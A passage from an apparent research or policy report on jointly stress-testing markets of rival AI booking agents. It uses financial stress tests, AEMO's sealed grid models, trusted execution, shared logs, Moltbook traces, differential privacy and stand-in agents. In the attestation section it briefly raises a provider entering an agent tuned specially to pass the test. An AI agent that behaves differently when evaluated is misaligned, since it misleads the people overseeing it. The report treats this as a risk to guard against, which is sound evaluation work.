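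More than half of the fund managers in the exercise thought they could meet urgent needs with extra repo, which is short-term borrowing against bonds. Yet over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money, but each judged, sensibly given its own position, that this was a bad week to lend.

Forecasts of initial margin, the collateral that clearing houses hold in case a member defaults, were further off. The median forecast by a clearing house's members was nine times the clearing house's own. The members had extrapolated from recent crises, which the clearing houses' models already took into account. Overestimating was the safer error, but the Bank warns that the same method could lead firms to underestimate initial margin in a different crisis.

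The government bond market coped, but only just. Banks would have absorbed only another £0.5 billion of long-dated bond sales before charging more. The corporate bond market did worse because sellers arrived much faster than buyers. No firm could have worked out either result from its own books.

Coverage was good for a first attempt. The participants accounted for over 60 per cent of trading in government bonds and about 74 per cent of banks' repo business in those bonds. The Bank had to estimate the rest, and its sample over-represented large firms. It is harder to judge how accurately the test reproduced firms' behaviour, because firms reported what they would do, and the Bank thinks decision-makers might be more cautious in a real crisis.

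The results also became outdated quickly. The exercise started from the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the repo market for government bonds. By the time the report came out 13 months later, they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the shock struck again and banks also cut their repo lending to hedge funds by a tenth, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more government bonds, which would more than double their sales in the original exercise.

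A second exercise, the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), is under way. It asks 46 volunteer firms how they would act in a five-year global recession. It covers private markets, meaning loans to companies and stakes in them that don't trade on public exchanges. After the first round, participants get a summary of how the others responded and may revise their answers. The exercise launched in December 2025, and the final report is due in 2027. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* attributes this pace partly to the need to limit the burden on the firms.

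The Bank of England has also begun to worry about AI agents. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, mentions recent incidents that show how hard it is to control both single agents and the way many agents interact.

### Response rounds for booking agents

Booking agents could get through rounds much faster than banks can, because they answer in seconds. In the hotel market, let *q* be the share of reservation requests that succeed, and let *R*ₖ(*q*) be the number of rooms that provider *k*'s agents request when they expect that share. The providers report these numbers, and the coordinator calculates the new share:

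*q*′ = 3,000 / (*R*_A + *R*_B + *R*_C + *R*_D), up to a maximum of 1

It sends *q*′ back to the providers and repeats until the figure settles.

At first all the agents expect to succeed, so *q* = 1. A, B and C request 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 rooms. D's 500 agents request three each, or 1,500. That makes 6,000 requests for 3,000 rooms, so *q*′ = 0.5. Suppose that agents from A, B and C request a second room as a precaution when they learn that half of all requests fail. Requests rise to 10,500 and the success rate drops to 29 per cent. If no agent responds by asking for still more, the next round gives the same result and the process stops. In this example, news of a shortage makes the shortage worse, which no provider could have learned by testing only its own agent.

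But the coordinator may have caused that behaviour. On the real day, nobody tells the agents what share of requests succeed, so they find out only as their own requests fail. The coordinator should therefore pass on only what an agent in the market could observe.

Rounds also lose the order of events, so the coordinator has to assume one. The 6,000 requests in the first round leave 3,000 guests without rooms if D's agents act first, 2,000 if they act last, and about 2,300 if every request has the same chance of getting a room. The Bank could use daily steps because firms needed days to raise money or sell assets, but agents could take all the rooms within a minute. Response rounds therefore suit slower changes better, such as hotels adjusting their prices over a week.

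To allow for variation between runs, each provider could report the results of 20 runs instead of a single number. The coordinator could then draw one result at random from each provider, combine them, and repeat this many times to get a range of outcomes.

The coordinator sees only totals that the providers calculated themselves, not individual messages or reservations. To catch mistakes and flattering answers, it could use the Bank's method of comparing both sides of a deal. If A reports that its agents would cancel 200 rooms at a hotel chain and the chain expects 20 cancellations, at least one of them is wrong, which is useful to know even if both are honest.

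### Sealed models on the Australian grid

Electricity operators have run companies' secret models together in one simulation. A new solar farm or battery connects to the grid through inverters, whose control software reacts to a fault within thousandths of a second. Two plants that work well separately can disturb each other. Manufacturers keep the software secret and often release new versions.

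The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) simulates the grid in four states using detailed models of these plants. To protect the manufacturers, AEMO used to bar companies applying for a connection from using this simulation (AEMO, 2023). These applicants had to test their designs on a simplified model of the grid, without the other plants. This is much like provider A's test, in which every guest got a room because nobody else was booking.

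AEMO launched its Connections Simulation Tool in November 2022 to let applicants use the full simulation without seeing what is in it. An applicant uploads a model of its plant through a web portal, and AEMO's engineers connect it to the grid model. The applicant then simulates faults on virtual machines that AEMO creates for it. AEMO destroys these machines afterwards, according to ESIG's *March 2023 Webinar QA* (2023). The applicant sees its own plant and the point where it joins the grid, but none of its neighbours. AEMO's *Connections Simulation Tool FAQs* state that the tool is optional and doesn't replace the formal assessment.

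The first user, a team of engineers at a battery manufacturer, ran about 15 studies in five weeks. They found the tool slow but very helpful for tuning, and said some of the studies would have been impossible without it. AEMO had received 54 expressions of interest before the launch, but by mid-2023 only 14 organisations had signed agreements and two were using the tool. Some organisations had cut optional costs, and at others the lawyers took so long over the agreement that the project no longer needed the tool. Users' most common request was to see more of the surrounding grid. Britain's system operator, NESO, is now developing a similar tool, partly to avoid long negotiations over non-disclosure agreements.

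### Trusting a model that nobody can read

AEMO can rely on models with hidden contents because it checks them against the real plants. AEMO's *Power Systems Model Guidelines* (2023) set the tolerances. For example, if a model predicts that a plant's output will change by 50 megawatts after a fault, the real output must stay within 5 megawatts of the prediction for 95 per cent of the measurements taken during the disturbance. A model is also unacceptable if it keeps running smoothly under conditions that would shut down the real plant.

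The owner tests the plant on site and then keeps monitoring it. After a real disturbance on the grid, it compares the plant's measured response with the model's prediction and sends AEMO the results. If new firmware changes how the plant reacts, the owner must supply a new model and evidence of its accuracy. AEMO can restrict a plant's operation if errors in its model put the grid at risk.

Experience justifies this strictness. In many cases, simpler models had predicted that plants would recover from a fault much faster than they really did. AEMO learned this from connection applications and from its investigation of a statewide blackout in South Australia, according to AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules.

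AEMO lets manufacturers hide the contents of their most detailed models, provided that legitimate users can still do their studies. But it also requires simpler models of the same plants, and according to AEMO's *Modelling requirements*, the source code for those goes only to AEMO. A neutral operator of sealed booking agents would probably have nothing comparable. Sealing isn't perfect protection for the owner either, since AEMC records a worry that outsiders could work out a model's secrets from its behaviour.

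The most useful idea to borrow is the check after a real event. When a hotel closes, the booking site has a record of what D's agents did. The operator could put D's sealed agent through the same hour and compare its behavior with that record. The operator would have to compare rates instead of single curves, because the agent won't do exactly the same thing twice. The companies might agree, for example, that the share of agents reserving extra rooms may differ by no more than two percentage points.

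Other parts of the precedent don't transfer so well. AEMO changed the version of each of its two main simulation programs only twice between 2009 and 2023, whereas a booking company can rewrite its agent's prompt in an afternoon. Under AEMO's firmware rule, any rewrite that changed the agent's behaviour would require a new package and new evidence.

Timing is also a problem. Ramamurthy (2024) describes an AEMO project to speed up its detailed grid simulations, partly by finding the slowest plant models. A slow grid simulation can still give the right answer, because the simulator sets the clock for every model in it. But a booking agent that calls an outside service has to wait for the reply in real time, which the simulator doesn't control.

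Those outside calls are the biggest obstacle. An inverter model contains everything it needs to respond, but most booking agents send their text to a language model on another company's servers. The agent doesn't work if the operator blocks the connection, but allowing it sends details of the test to that company, and the model can change between runs.

### When the test data is secret too

Some recent tools keep the test private instead of the agent. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Developers try out an agent on a small sample of data, then submit it in a container. The platform runs the agent on hidden scenarios and returns scores on six measures and a list of failures grouped by type, such as poor handling of missing data. It never returns the record of the run, which could reveal a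 factory's data. By early 2026 the platform had served 225 users and run over 300 evaluations.

*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) tests agents that search for security weaknesses in records of a company's accounts, permissions and settings. A company can run the whole test in-house on its own records, including the questions and scoring, or use invented organisations for public comparison.

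The benchmark also partly solves the problem of outside calls. It imitates the interfaces of outside software suppliers and answers from a frozen copy of the data, so an agent can query them as it would in real use and get the same reply every time. An operator of sealed booking agents could imitate map, payment and hotel-search services the same way, but not the language model itself. Both tools test one participant's agent at a time. They show how to keep secrets during a test, but nobody has used them to run a market of rival agents.

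### Trusted execution

An agent described as "sealed" may have little protection. Anyone who controls a machine can open an ordinary container image on it and read the agent's system prompt, so the agent's owner has to trust the operator not to look. A trusted execution environment removes much of the need for that trust. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read it. Recent data-centre graphics processors offer similar protection, which matters because large language models run on them.

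To take part, D encrypts its agent and sends it to the operator along with a loader, a small unencrypted program that all the companies have inspected. Three steps follow:

1. **Measurement.** As the loader starts, the processor calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes.
2. **Attestation.** D sends the loader a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and a public key that the loader has just created. D checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
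3. **Key release.** If the fingerprint is the expected one, D uses the loader's public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the agent, and sends it. Only the loader can read it. The loader unlocks the agent inside the protected memory and starts it.

The loader can then include a fingerprint of the agent in a second signed report for the organiser and the other companies. They still can't read D's agent, but they can confirm that Tuesday's and Wednesday's runs used the same one, which closes the main loophole in remote participation.

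Attestation proves which code a genuine chip loaded, but not that customers get the same code, so D could still enter an agent specially tuned for the test. To rule this out, D would have to run its public agent on the same kind of hardware and let outsiders compare the fingerprints. Apple similarly publishes the fingerprints of the software on the servers behind some of its AI features, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose fingerprint isn't on the public list. If booking companies did this, anyone could also see when a test had gone out of date, because the public agent's fingerprint would no longer match the tested agent's.

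Attestation also does not prove that an agent behaves well. The fingerprint of an agent that reserves three rooms for every guest is as valid as that of an agent that reserves one.

The fingerprint also covers only what runs inside the protected memory. If D's agent calls GPT or Claude over the internet, attestation confirms D's scaffold but not the model, which may matter just as much. Since nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined used models from three families, a complete test would need a few model developers to run their models in protected hardware too. Everyone would also have to trust the chip makers. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted signing keys from such processors, so the machine would still have to be kept in a guarded room.

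### Explaining a failure

Suppose the joint test ends with 3,000 guests without rooms. What the organiser can find out depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the organiser can examine | What stays with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Remote participation | Messages, reservations and their times | Version, prompt, memory and reasoning |
| Response rounds | Reported totals and the owner's explanation | Every message and reservation, and everything inside the agent |
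| Sealed package | Messages, reservations and times, in runs it can repeat | Prompt, memory and reasoning |
| Trusted execution | Messages, reservations and times, in repeatable runs with a confirmed version | Prompt, memory and reasoning |

An organiser that can repeat runs can at least find out whose agents made the difference. It replaces D's 500 agents with copies of A's and closes the hotel again. This time 2,000 guests are left without rooms instead of 3,000, so D's agents accounted for 1,000 of them. If several companies' agents contribute, the organiser can try every combination of real and replaced agents. With four providers, that means 2⁴ = 16 markets, or 320 runs if each market is run twenty times.

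Such swaps show that D's agents caused the trouble, but not why. The cause might be a line in D's prompt about keeping the guest's options open, or how the model responds to the word "cancelled". Only D can check, and it may not want to tell its competitors what it finds.

Some failures are not the fault of any single agent. Suppose C's agent treats a room "on hold" as booked, while the hotel's agent releases held rooms after ten minutes. C's engineers see a successful booking in their log, and the hotel's engineers see a hold that expired normally in theirs. The mistake is obvious only to someone who can read both logs, but under all four arrangements each owner keeps its agent's reasoning to itself.

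Trusted execution might offer a way round this. The companies could agree on an analysis program, inspect its code, and run it inside the protected hardware, where it would read every agent's log and release only a short list of causes. Patel and colleagues already do part of this without special hardware. Their program uses a language model to diagnose failures, matches them to known types, and groups the rest into new types, so it can report kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. But the model may misdiagnose some failures, and a company that disputed a diagnosis would have to open its logs to disprove it.

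## Sharing records of agent behaviour and private user data

A company that won't enter its agent in a joint test may still share records of what the agent has done. A tester can then simulate the market with substitute agents that behave as the records suggest. For the hotel market, the tester needs to know each provider's share of the agents, who deals with whom, what travellers typically ask for, and how each provider's agents respond to a price rise or a cancellation.

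| Record | What a tester can take from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full message logs | Typical requests, response habits, order of events | The other side's reasons |
| Signed logs joined across companies | The mix of agents, who deals with whom | Often the content of messages |
| Incident reports | Chains of events that ended badly | How often the same events ended well |
| Summary statistics | Typical requests, busy hours | What any one agent did next |
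| Public traces | Who replies to whom, which tools developers install | Who controls an agent, and for what purpose |

Full logs are the most useful records and the hardest to get. A's engineers could use D's logs to work out how high D's agents will bid, and anyone who read the logs would learn where D's customers are travelling and with whom. A tester could also use the logs to train imitations of D's agents.

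Incident reports reveal much less. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) compares them to flight recorders and supports a common standard for recording the sequence of decisions without proprietary logic. D might report that its agent received a cancellation, reserved three rooms and released two of them 40 minutes later. A tester could write a scenario from this report without seeing D's prompt, but couldn't tell how often D's agents do this during rushes.

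### Joining logs across companies

Some failures, such as the confusion over held rooms between C's agent and the hotel's, become visible only when somebody compares the two companies' logs. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions and a shared identity system link the records. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the company can produce and anyone can check. It stops D from quietly rewriting its log after the hotel closes, but it doesn't prove that the original entry was true.

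*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log of this kind. Each entry records the requesting agent's identity, the model that acted, the time, the tool it called and a hash of the details it passed. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain. A tester could use such logs to count the agents and models in the market and map who deals with whom. But a request to "reserve three rooms" would appear only as a hash, which would hide the number of rooms, the detail that matters.

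Hashing simple requests doesn't keep them very private. With 200 hotels, 365 dates and up to five rooms, there are only 365,000 possible requests. A laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for matches, unless the company mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

*HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which each company continuously publishes a fingerprint of its whole log but releases the entries only under legal process, with proof that they were in the log all along. The design is for investigations after an accident, but companies could agree by contract to release entries to a test organiser in the same way.

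Linking records across agents can make it much easier to identify those responsible for an incident. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) measured how well an auditor could do this, using a score that penalises both missing responsible agents and wrongly blaming others. The auditor scored 29.7 per cent on average with the protocols' own records and 95.5 per cent with a record that linked events across agents. The linked record also included extra details, such as the agents' plans, so linking may not account for the whole gain.

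Few companies could produce such a record today. According to *HANSARD*, the evidence is usually split among the model provider, the agent framework, the tool provider and the company that deployed the agent. A2A supplies only an identifier for matching messages, and MCP has no audit feature. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as normal when several parties run agents.

### What 177,000 tools reveal

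Researchers can study public traces of agent behaviour without anyone's permission. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub and a public registry for MCP servers and found 19,388, which offered 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Stein then used monthly downloads to estimate how much agents use each tool. By this estimate, the share of use that went to action tools rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026, largely because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. A tester should therefore include agents that click through the booking site like a person, as well as agents that connect to it directly.

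The study is less useful for estimating how many agents do each kind of task. Software development tools made up 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. But downloads show how often a tool was installed rather than how often agents called it, and Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures. The count also misses tools that run on a remote server, including the ready-made connectors in chatbots that many travellers would use to reach a hotel site. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

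Sources differ widely on what agents are used for. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 92 per cent of the MCP downloads in Stein's comparison, but only 30 per cent of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. A simulation based on the download figures would consist mostly of programming assistants and have hardly any agents that help with travel.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

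Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, seems to offer a record of agents dealing with one another, which the tool counts lack. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a public archive of the network's first 100 days, with 3.1 million posts by 179,062 agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) analyses another public dataset, with 149,574 agent profiles that include the model each agent reportedly runs on.

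*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) maps who replied to whom during Moltbook's first two weeks. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent returned the comment only about once in 100 cases. Agents made 85.9 per cent of their first contacts through new posts with few votes. Most first contacts therefore depended on how the feed ranked posts, and a booking site that ranks offers differently would bring different agents together.

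It's also unclear how far the agents acted on their own. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding an exposed database that showed 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. People could also post while posing as agents. Even a genuine agent follows files in which its owner sets its beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) adds that Moltbook doesn't verify whether an agent is autonomous or operated by a person.

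Li tried to separate the two by timing. Most agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each author with at least five posts, Li calculated

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

A low value means regular posting. Of 9,838 authors, Li counts the 15.3 per cent who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent who scored above 1 as human-influenced.

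CoV can misclassify autonomous agents, so these shares deserve caution. If an agent wakes every four hours and decides without human help whether to post, and posts with probability *p* each time, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups therefore has a CoV of 0.87 and falls outside the autonomous category. Moltbook also shut down for about 44 hours during the study, so an agent that posted every four hours for the rest of the fortnight would have a CoV just over 1, unless the calculation left out the shutdown. In three-day windows after the restart, Li classified between 39 and 48 per cent of active authors as autonomous.

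A tester can correct for some of this. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments in Li's data, almost all on one day, and their comments would be easy to remove. An agent's goals are harder to recover. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't establish how far the agents made their own decisions or whether they had stable goals. For example, the behaviour of a traveller's agent makes little sense to a tester who doesn't know the traveller's budget and deadline.

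### What the providers publish

Model providers know a lot about why people use their systems, and they now publish some of it. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, has Claude answer a researcher's questions about each conversation in a sample. The system groups similar answers, drops small groups, and returns descriptions and percentages for the rest. *Clio* (2024) reports that, in an early test on invented data, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

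In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and none of the researchers saw any of the conversations. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. This suggests that simulated travellers should sometimes change their minds halfway through.

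The researchers had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with more casual and creative use than real Claude traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the categories.

The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Other companies build agents on Claude through the API, so a travel company's booking agent would not have been in the sample. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) does cover API traffic, in monthly totals.

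The June report also switched from week-long samples to continuous ones, which reveal hourly patterns. For example, recipe requests at 6 p.m. are 2.3 times their average. A tester could use figures like these to decide when invented users become active. The report also indicates how closely people supervise their agents. In chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

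OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it misses much of what OpenAI's agents do. Both companies' statistics are recent and good evidence of what people ask for. But each company's statistics cover only its own users, and testers can't use them to learn what happened when a user's agent interacted with somebody else's agent.

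### Shocks that nobody has recorded

Even a perfect set of logs covers only situations that have occurred. D's agents may have made a million single-room bookings on quiet days, but those records would provide almost no evidence of how the agents would behave on a day when 5,000 travellers lose their rooms at once.

More data helps if the shock is local. Suppose a large hotel closes without warning once every five years in any given city, and D changes its agent every month. The chance that the current version has operated during a closure in a particular city is about 1 in 60. But if D operates in 600 similar cities, it should see about ten closures a month, and it could find the three-room habit in its logs. The logs would still contain no record of a shock that hits every city at once, such as the failure of a payment network.

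Small samples also leave the true rate of a behaviour uncertain. If D's logs contain 30 cancellations in a rush and its agents never reserved an extra room, the true rate of extra reservations could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit applies only to rushes like those in the logs.

Testers can more easily predict regular surges in demand from usage records. Tax questions to Claude on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and a similar surge will probably come next year. These records don't show how agents behave when something they need is in short supply.

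The shutdown of Moltbook is the closest thing to a recorded shock, but Li gives conflicting explanations of how the agents came back. One is that every agent's login had expired, so agents with attentive owners returned first, and 87.7 per cent of authors in the first six hours had irregular timing. Another is that the scheduled agents needed no help and resumed before the human operators did. Anyone reproducing the recovery in a simulation would need to know which is right.

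In what economists call the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships measured under one government policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adapt. Agents may adapt too, and their owners can quickly rewrite their prompts. Logs are therefore better for checking that a simulation reproduces ordinary conditions than for predicting what agents will do in new ones. A simulation must pass that check before anyone trusts it in unusual conditions.

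### Sixty-nine people and their belongings

A simulation also needs users to give the agents instructions and data, and one way to get these instructions and data is to ask real people. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent. Everyone had a budget of $100. The agents then traded on Slack, the office messaging service, with no human involvement until the deals were done.

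Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods they had agreed to trade. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four markets produced 782 deals in total.

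Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Among 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus's advantage, estimated from all four markets, was $2.68 when selling and $2.45 when buying, for goods with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

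The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating deals by the two models as almost equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Customer complaints would therefore be a poor way to find out that one provider's agents are losing out to another's.

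Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after it adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Testers may still need to consider private instructions, though. Anthropic notes some tension with earlier work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. Anthropic's participants were also colleagues trading spare belongings, so they had little reason to be ruthless.

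*Project Deal* involved real users with real wishes, but all 69 agents were Claude. The experiment therefore can't show how Claude would fare against GPT or Gemini, or what happens when two companies' scaffolds have different rules for what counts as a deal. The interview method would still be easy to reuse with several providers. Travellers could consent to the same kind of interview, and each provider's agents could receive the same answers.

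### Invented travellers

Having a language model invent the travellers is cheaper. A tester can ask for 5,000 profiles, each with an age, a budget and a reason for the trip, without putting anyone's privacy at risk. But the invented travellers may not have the same preferences as real ones.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer a long social survey as each person. The model's answers matched the participants' answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. When the model had only demographic facts such as age and sex, the figure fell to about 71 per cent. A short invented profile is closer to those demographic facts than to an interview transcript, and there is no real person to check the model's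 answers against.

Synthetic travellers may also vary too little. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that when ChatGPT imitated American survey respondents, its answers were close to the real averages but varied less than real people's. Newer models may do better. But unusual travellers can matter most in a shortage, and a set of 5,000 typical travellers would leave them out. If 100 of the 5,000 stranded guests use wheelchairs and only 60 of the 3,000 free rooms are accessible, at least 40 people have nowhere suitable to sleep, however well the agents book.

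A tester could combine the two methods by interviewing a few hundred people to establish how much people vary, then adding invented profiles to reach the number needed. Data from real people can still mislead, as WildChat's misled researchers because its users came to a different service for different reasons.

### Hiding one person in a count

Providers that publish figures about real users need to stop readers from working backwards to an individual. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to each published figure. Suppose *X* is a set of records and *X*′ is the same set with one person added or removed. A publishing method *M* has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results *S*,

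P(*M*(*X*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*X*′) in *S*)

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's presence can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Anyone who reads the published figure therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the data.

The noise added to a simple count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1/ε = 10, and its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14. About 95 per cent of the time, the noise is between −30 and 30. If 20 users share some habit, the published figure will probably be between −10 and 50, which doesn't establish that the habit exists. Noise in that range changes a count of 20,000 users by at most 0.15 per cent.

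D's 500 agents that reserve extra rooms would show up clearly in a citywide count. But a simulation also needs the locations of those reservations, and if the agents are spread evenly over 25 neighbourhoods, the noise hides the 20 in each neighbourhood. Adding more overlapping counts increases the noise. Under the simplest accounting rule, 100 such counts have to share the total of 0.1, so each gets 0.001 and the standard deviation of its noise rises to about 1,400, enough to hide all 500 agents even in a citywide count.

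The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. OpenAI adds enough noise to its *Signals* figures to guarantee privacy for each message, so someone who sends many messages gets weaker protection. With ε = 0.1 for each message, a traveller who sent 50 could make some results up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as they would be without those messages.

Readers also need to know how much noise the data contains, or they may mistake the noise for a trend. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation that explains the noise in two sets of Wikipedia page-view figures, one protected by differential privacy and the other by rounding.

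This protection may remove the information a stress test needs. Suppose one traveller's agent reserves a room on each of three booking sites and cancels two of them an hour later. Each site records one ordinary reservation, and two also record an ordinary cancellation. Only a record that links the agent's activity across all three sites shows that it took three rooms off the market for an hour. Because such a record is linked, and may also be rare, it is easy to trace to a person.

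Better privacy protection tends to remove more of these records. Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the figures it was about to publish. They identified no users but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

D could instead run the hotel scenario on its own servers with its real, linked records and publish only the number of stranded guests. If adding or removing one traveller could change that number by at most three, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 42 would protect everyone, which is small compared with 2,000. The limit of three is hard to prove, because one extra reservation during a rush can set off a chain of others.

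### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Secure aggregation lets companies calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose that in the first minutes of the rush A's agents request 2,000 rooms, B's 1,500, C's 1,000 and D's 1,500. Each company agrees on a secret random number with each of its neighbours in a ring: 5,210 for A and B, 830 for B and C, 7,400 for C and D, and 3,150 for D and A. One company in each pair adds the number to its figure and the other subtracts it:

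- A sends 2,000 + 5,210 − 3,150 = 4,060
- B sends 1,500 + 830 − 5,210 = −2,880
- C sends 1,000 + 7,400 − 830 = 7,570
- D sends 1,500 + 3,150 − 7,400 = −2,750

The four numbers add up to the true total of 6,000 because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. Full protocols set up a secret number between every pair of companies and use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, so that a masked figure reveals nothing about the real one. They also need a way to recover if a company drops out halfway, since its secret numbers would no longer cancel.

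This suits the response rounds described in the previous section, because the coordinator needs only the total number of rooms requested. It would also suit the monitoring that Reid and colleagues want, in which companies pool data to detect patterns that none could see alone, such as thousands of agents switching hotels at once. Rivals that pool figures must still comply with competition law.

But the coordinator can't tell from a total that D is the one with the unusual habit. Nobody can tell if D reports 500 requests instead of 1,500, and the coordinator can no longer compare what both sides of a deal reported. The method also gives little protection in a small group. If A, B and C share their figures, they can subtract them from the total to find D's.

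### Legal routes to the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person. It often still covers travel records after names are replaced with numbers, because a trip from Oslo to Lisbon on a particular night with three children and a wheelchair may be enough to identify the family. The law also restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. It gives researchers more latitude if they apply safeguards.

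Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, and Anthropic's threat model uses a test for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The test requires that nobody can single out one person's record, match it to information about that person held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about them. A record of one traveller's agent across three booking sites could easily fail the first two parts. A tester who needs such records will probably have to treat them as personal data and find a lawful basis for using them, such as consent.

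Users can consent to share their own records with researchers. The GDPR gives people a right to obtain much of the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, which they can then pass on to a researcher. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that AI companies build tools for such donations, report how people use their products, and pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Donors are volunteers, so they may not be typical users. But they can donate records from several providers, which lets a researcher link behaviour that no single company sees in full.

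The EU's Digital Services Act goes further because it can require a company to share data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it to study a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes if access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and the regulator decides whether to make them.

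Booking.com has been on the Commission's list since 2023. An approved researcher might therefore obtain records of how agents behave on the site during a rush, without the agreement of the companies that run the agents. The researcher would first have to argue that a rush for hotel rooms is a systemic risk under the Act, perhaps on consumer protection grounds. The records would cover only what reached the site. Obtaining D's prompts and reasoning would require agent providers to have a similar duty to share data, which the Act imposes only if the Commission designates the providers' own services.

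## Standard stand-in agents

A tester who cannot get the other companies' agents or their records can use stand-ins, which are fixed, published agents that no one in the market owns. A set for the hotel market might contain 20, some acting as hotels and others as rival buyers. Providers A, B, C and D could each run their own agent against all 20 without anyone's permission, and their scores would be comparable because they faced the same counterparties. Visibility is excellent on the stand-ins' side because anyone can read their prompts and messages. The weak point is fidelity, because no customer uses any of these 20 agents.

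Reid and colleagues suggest that, as a fallback, an organisation could build its own counterparties. It would then be testing against its own assumptions about how other agents behave. A standard set also rests on such assumptions, but everyone uses the same ones and can read them.

### Melting Pot

The method comes from research on agents that learn games by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates a game's world and rules from the "background population", the stand-in agents in it. Developers may train their agents in that world for as long as they like, but the agents encounter the background population only during testing.

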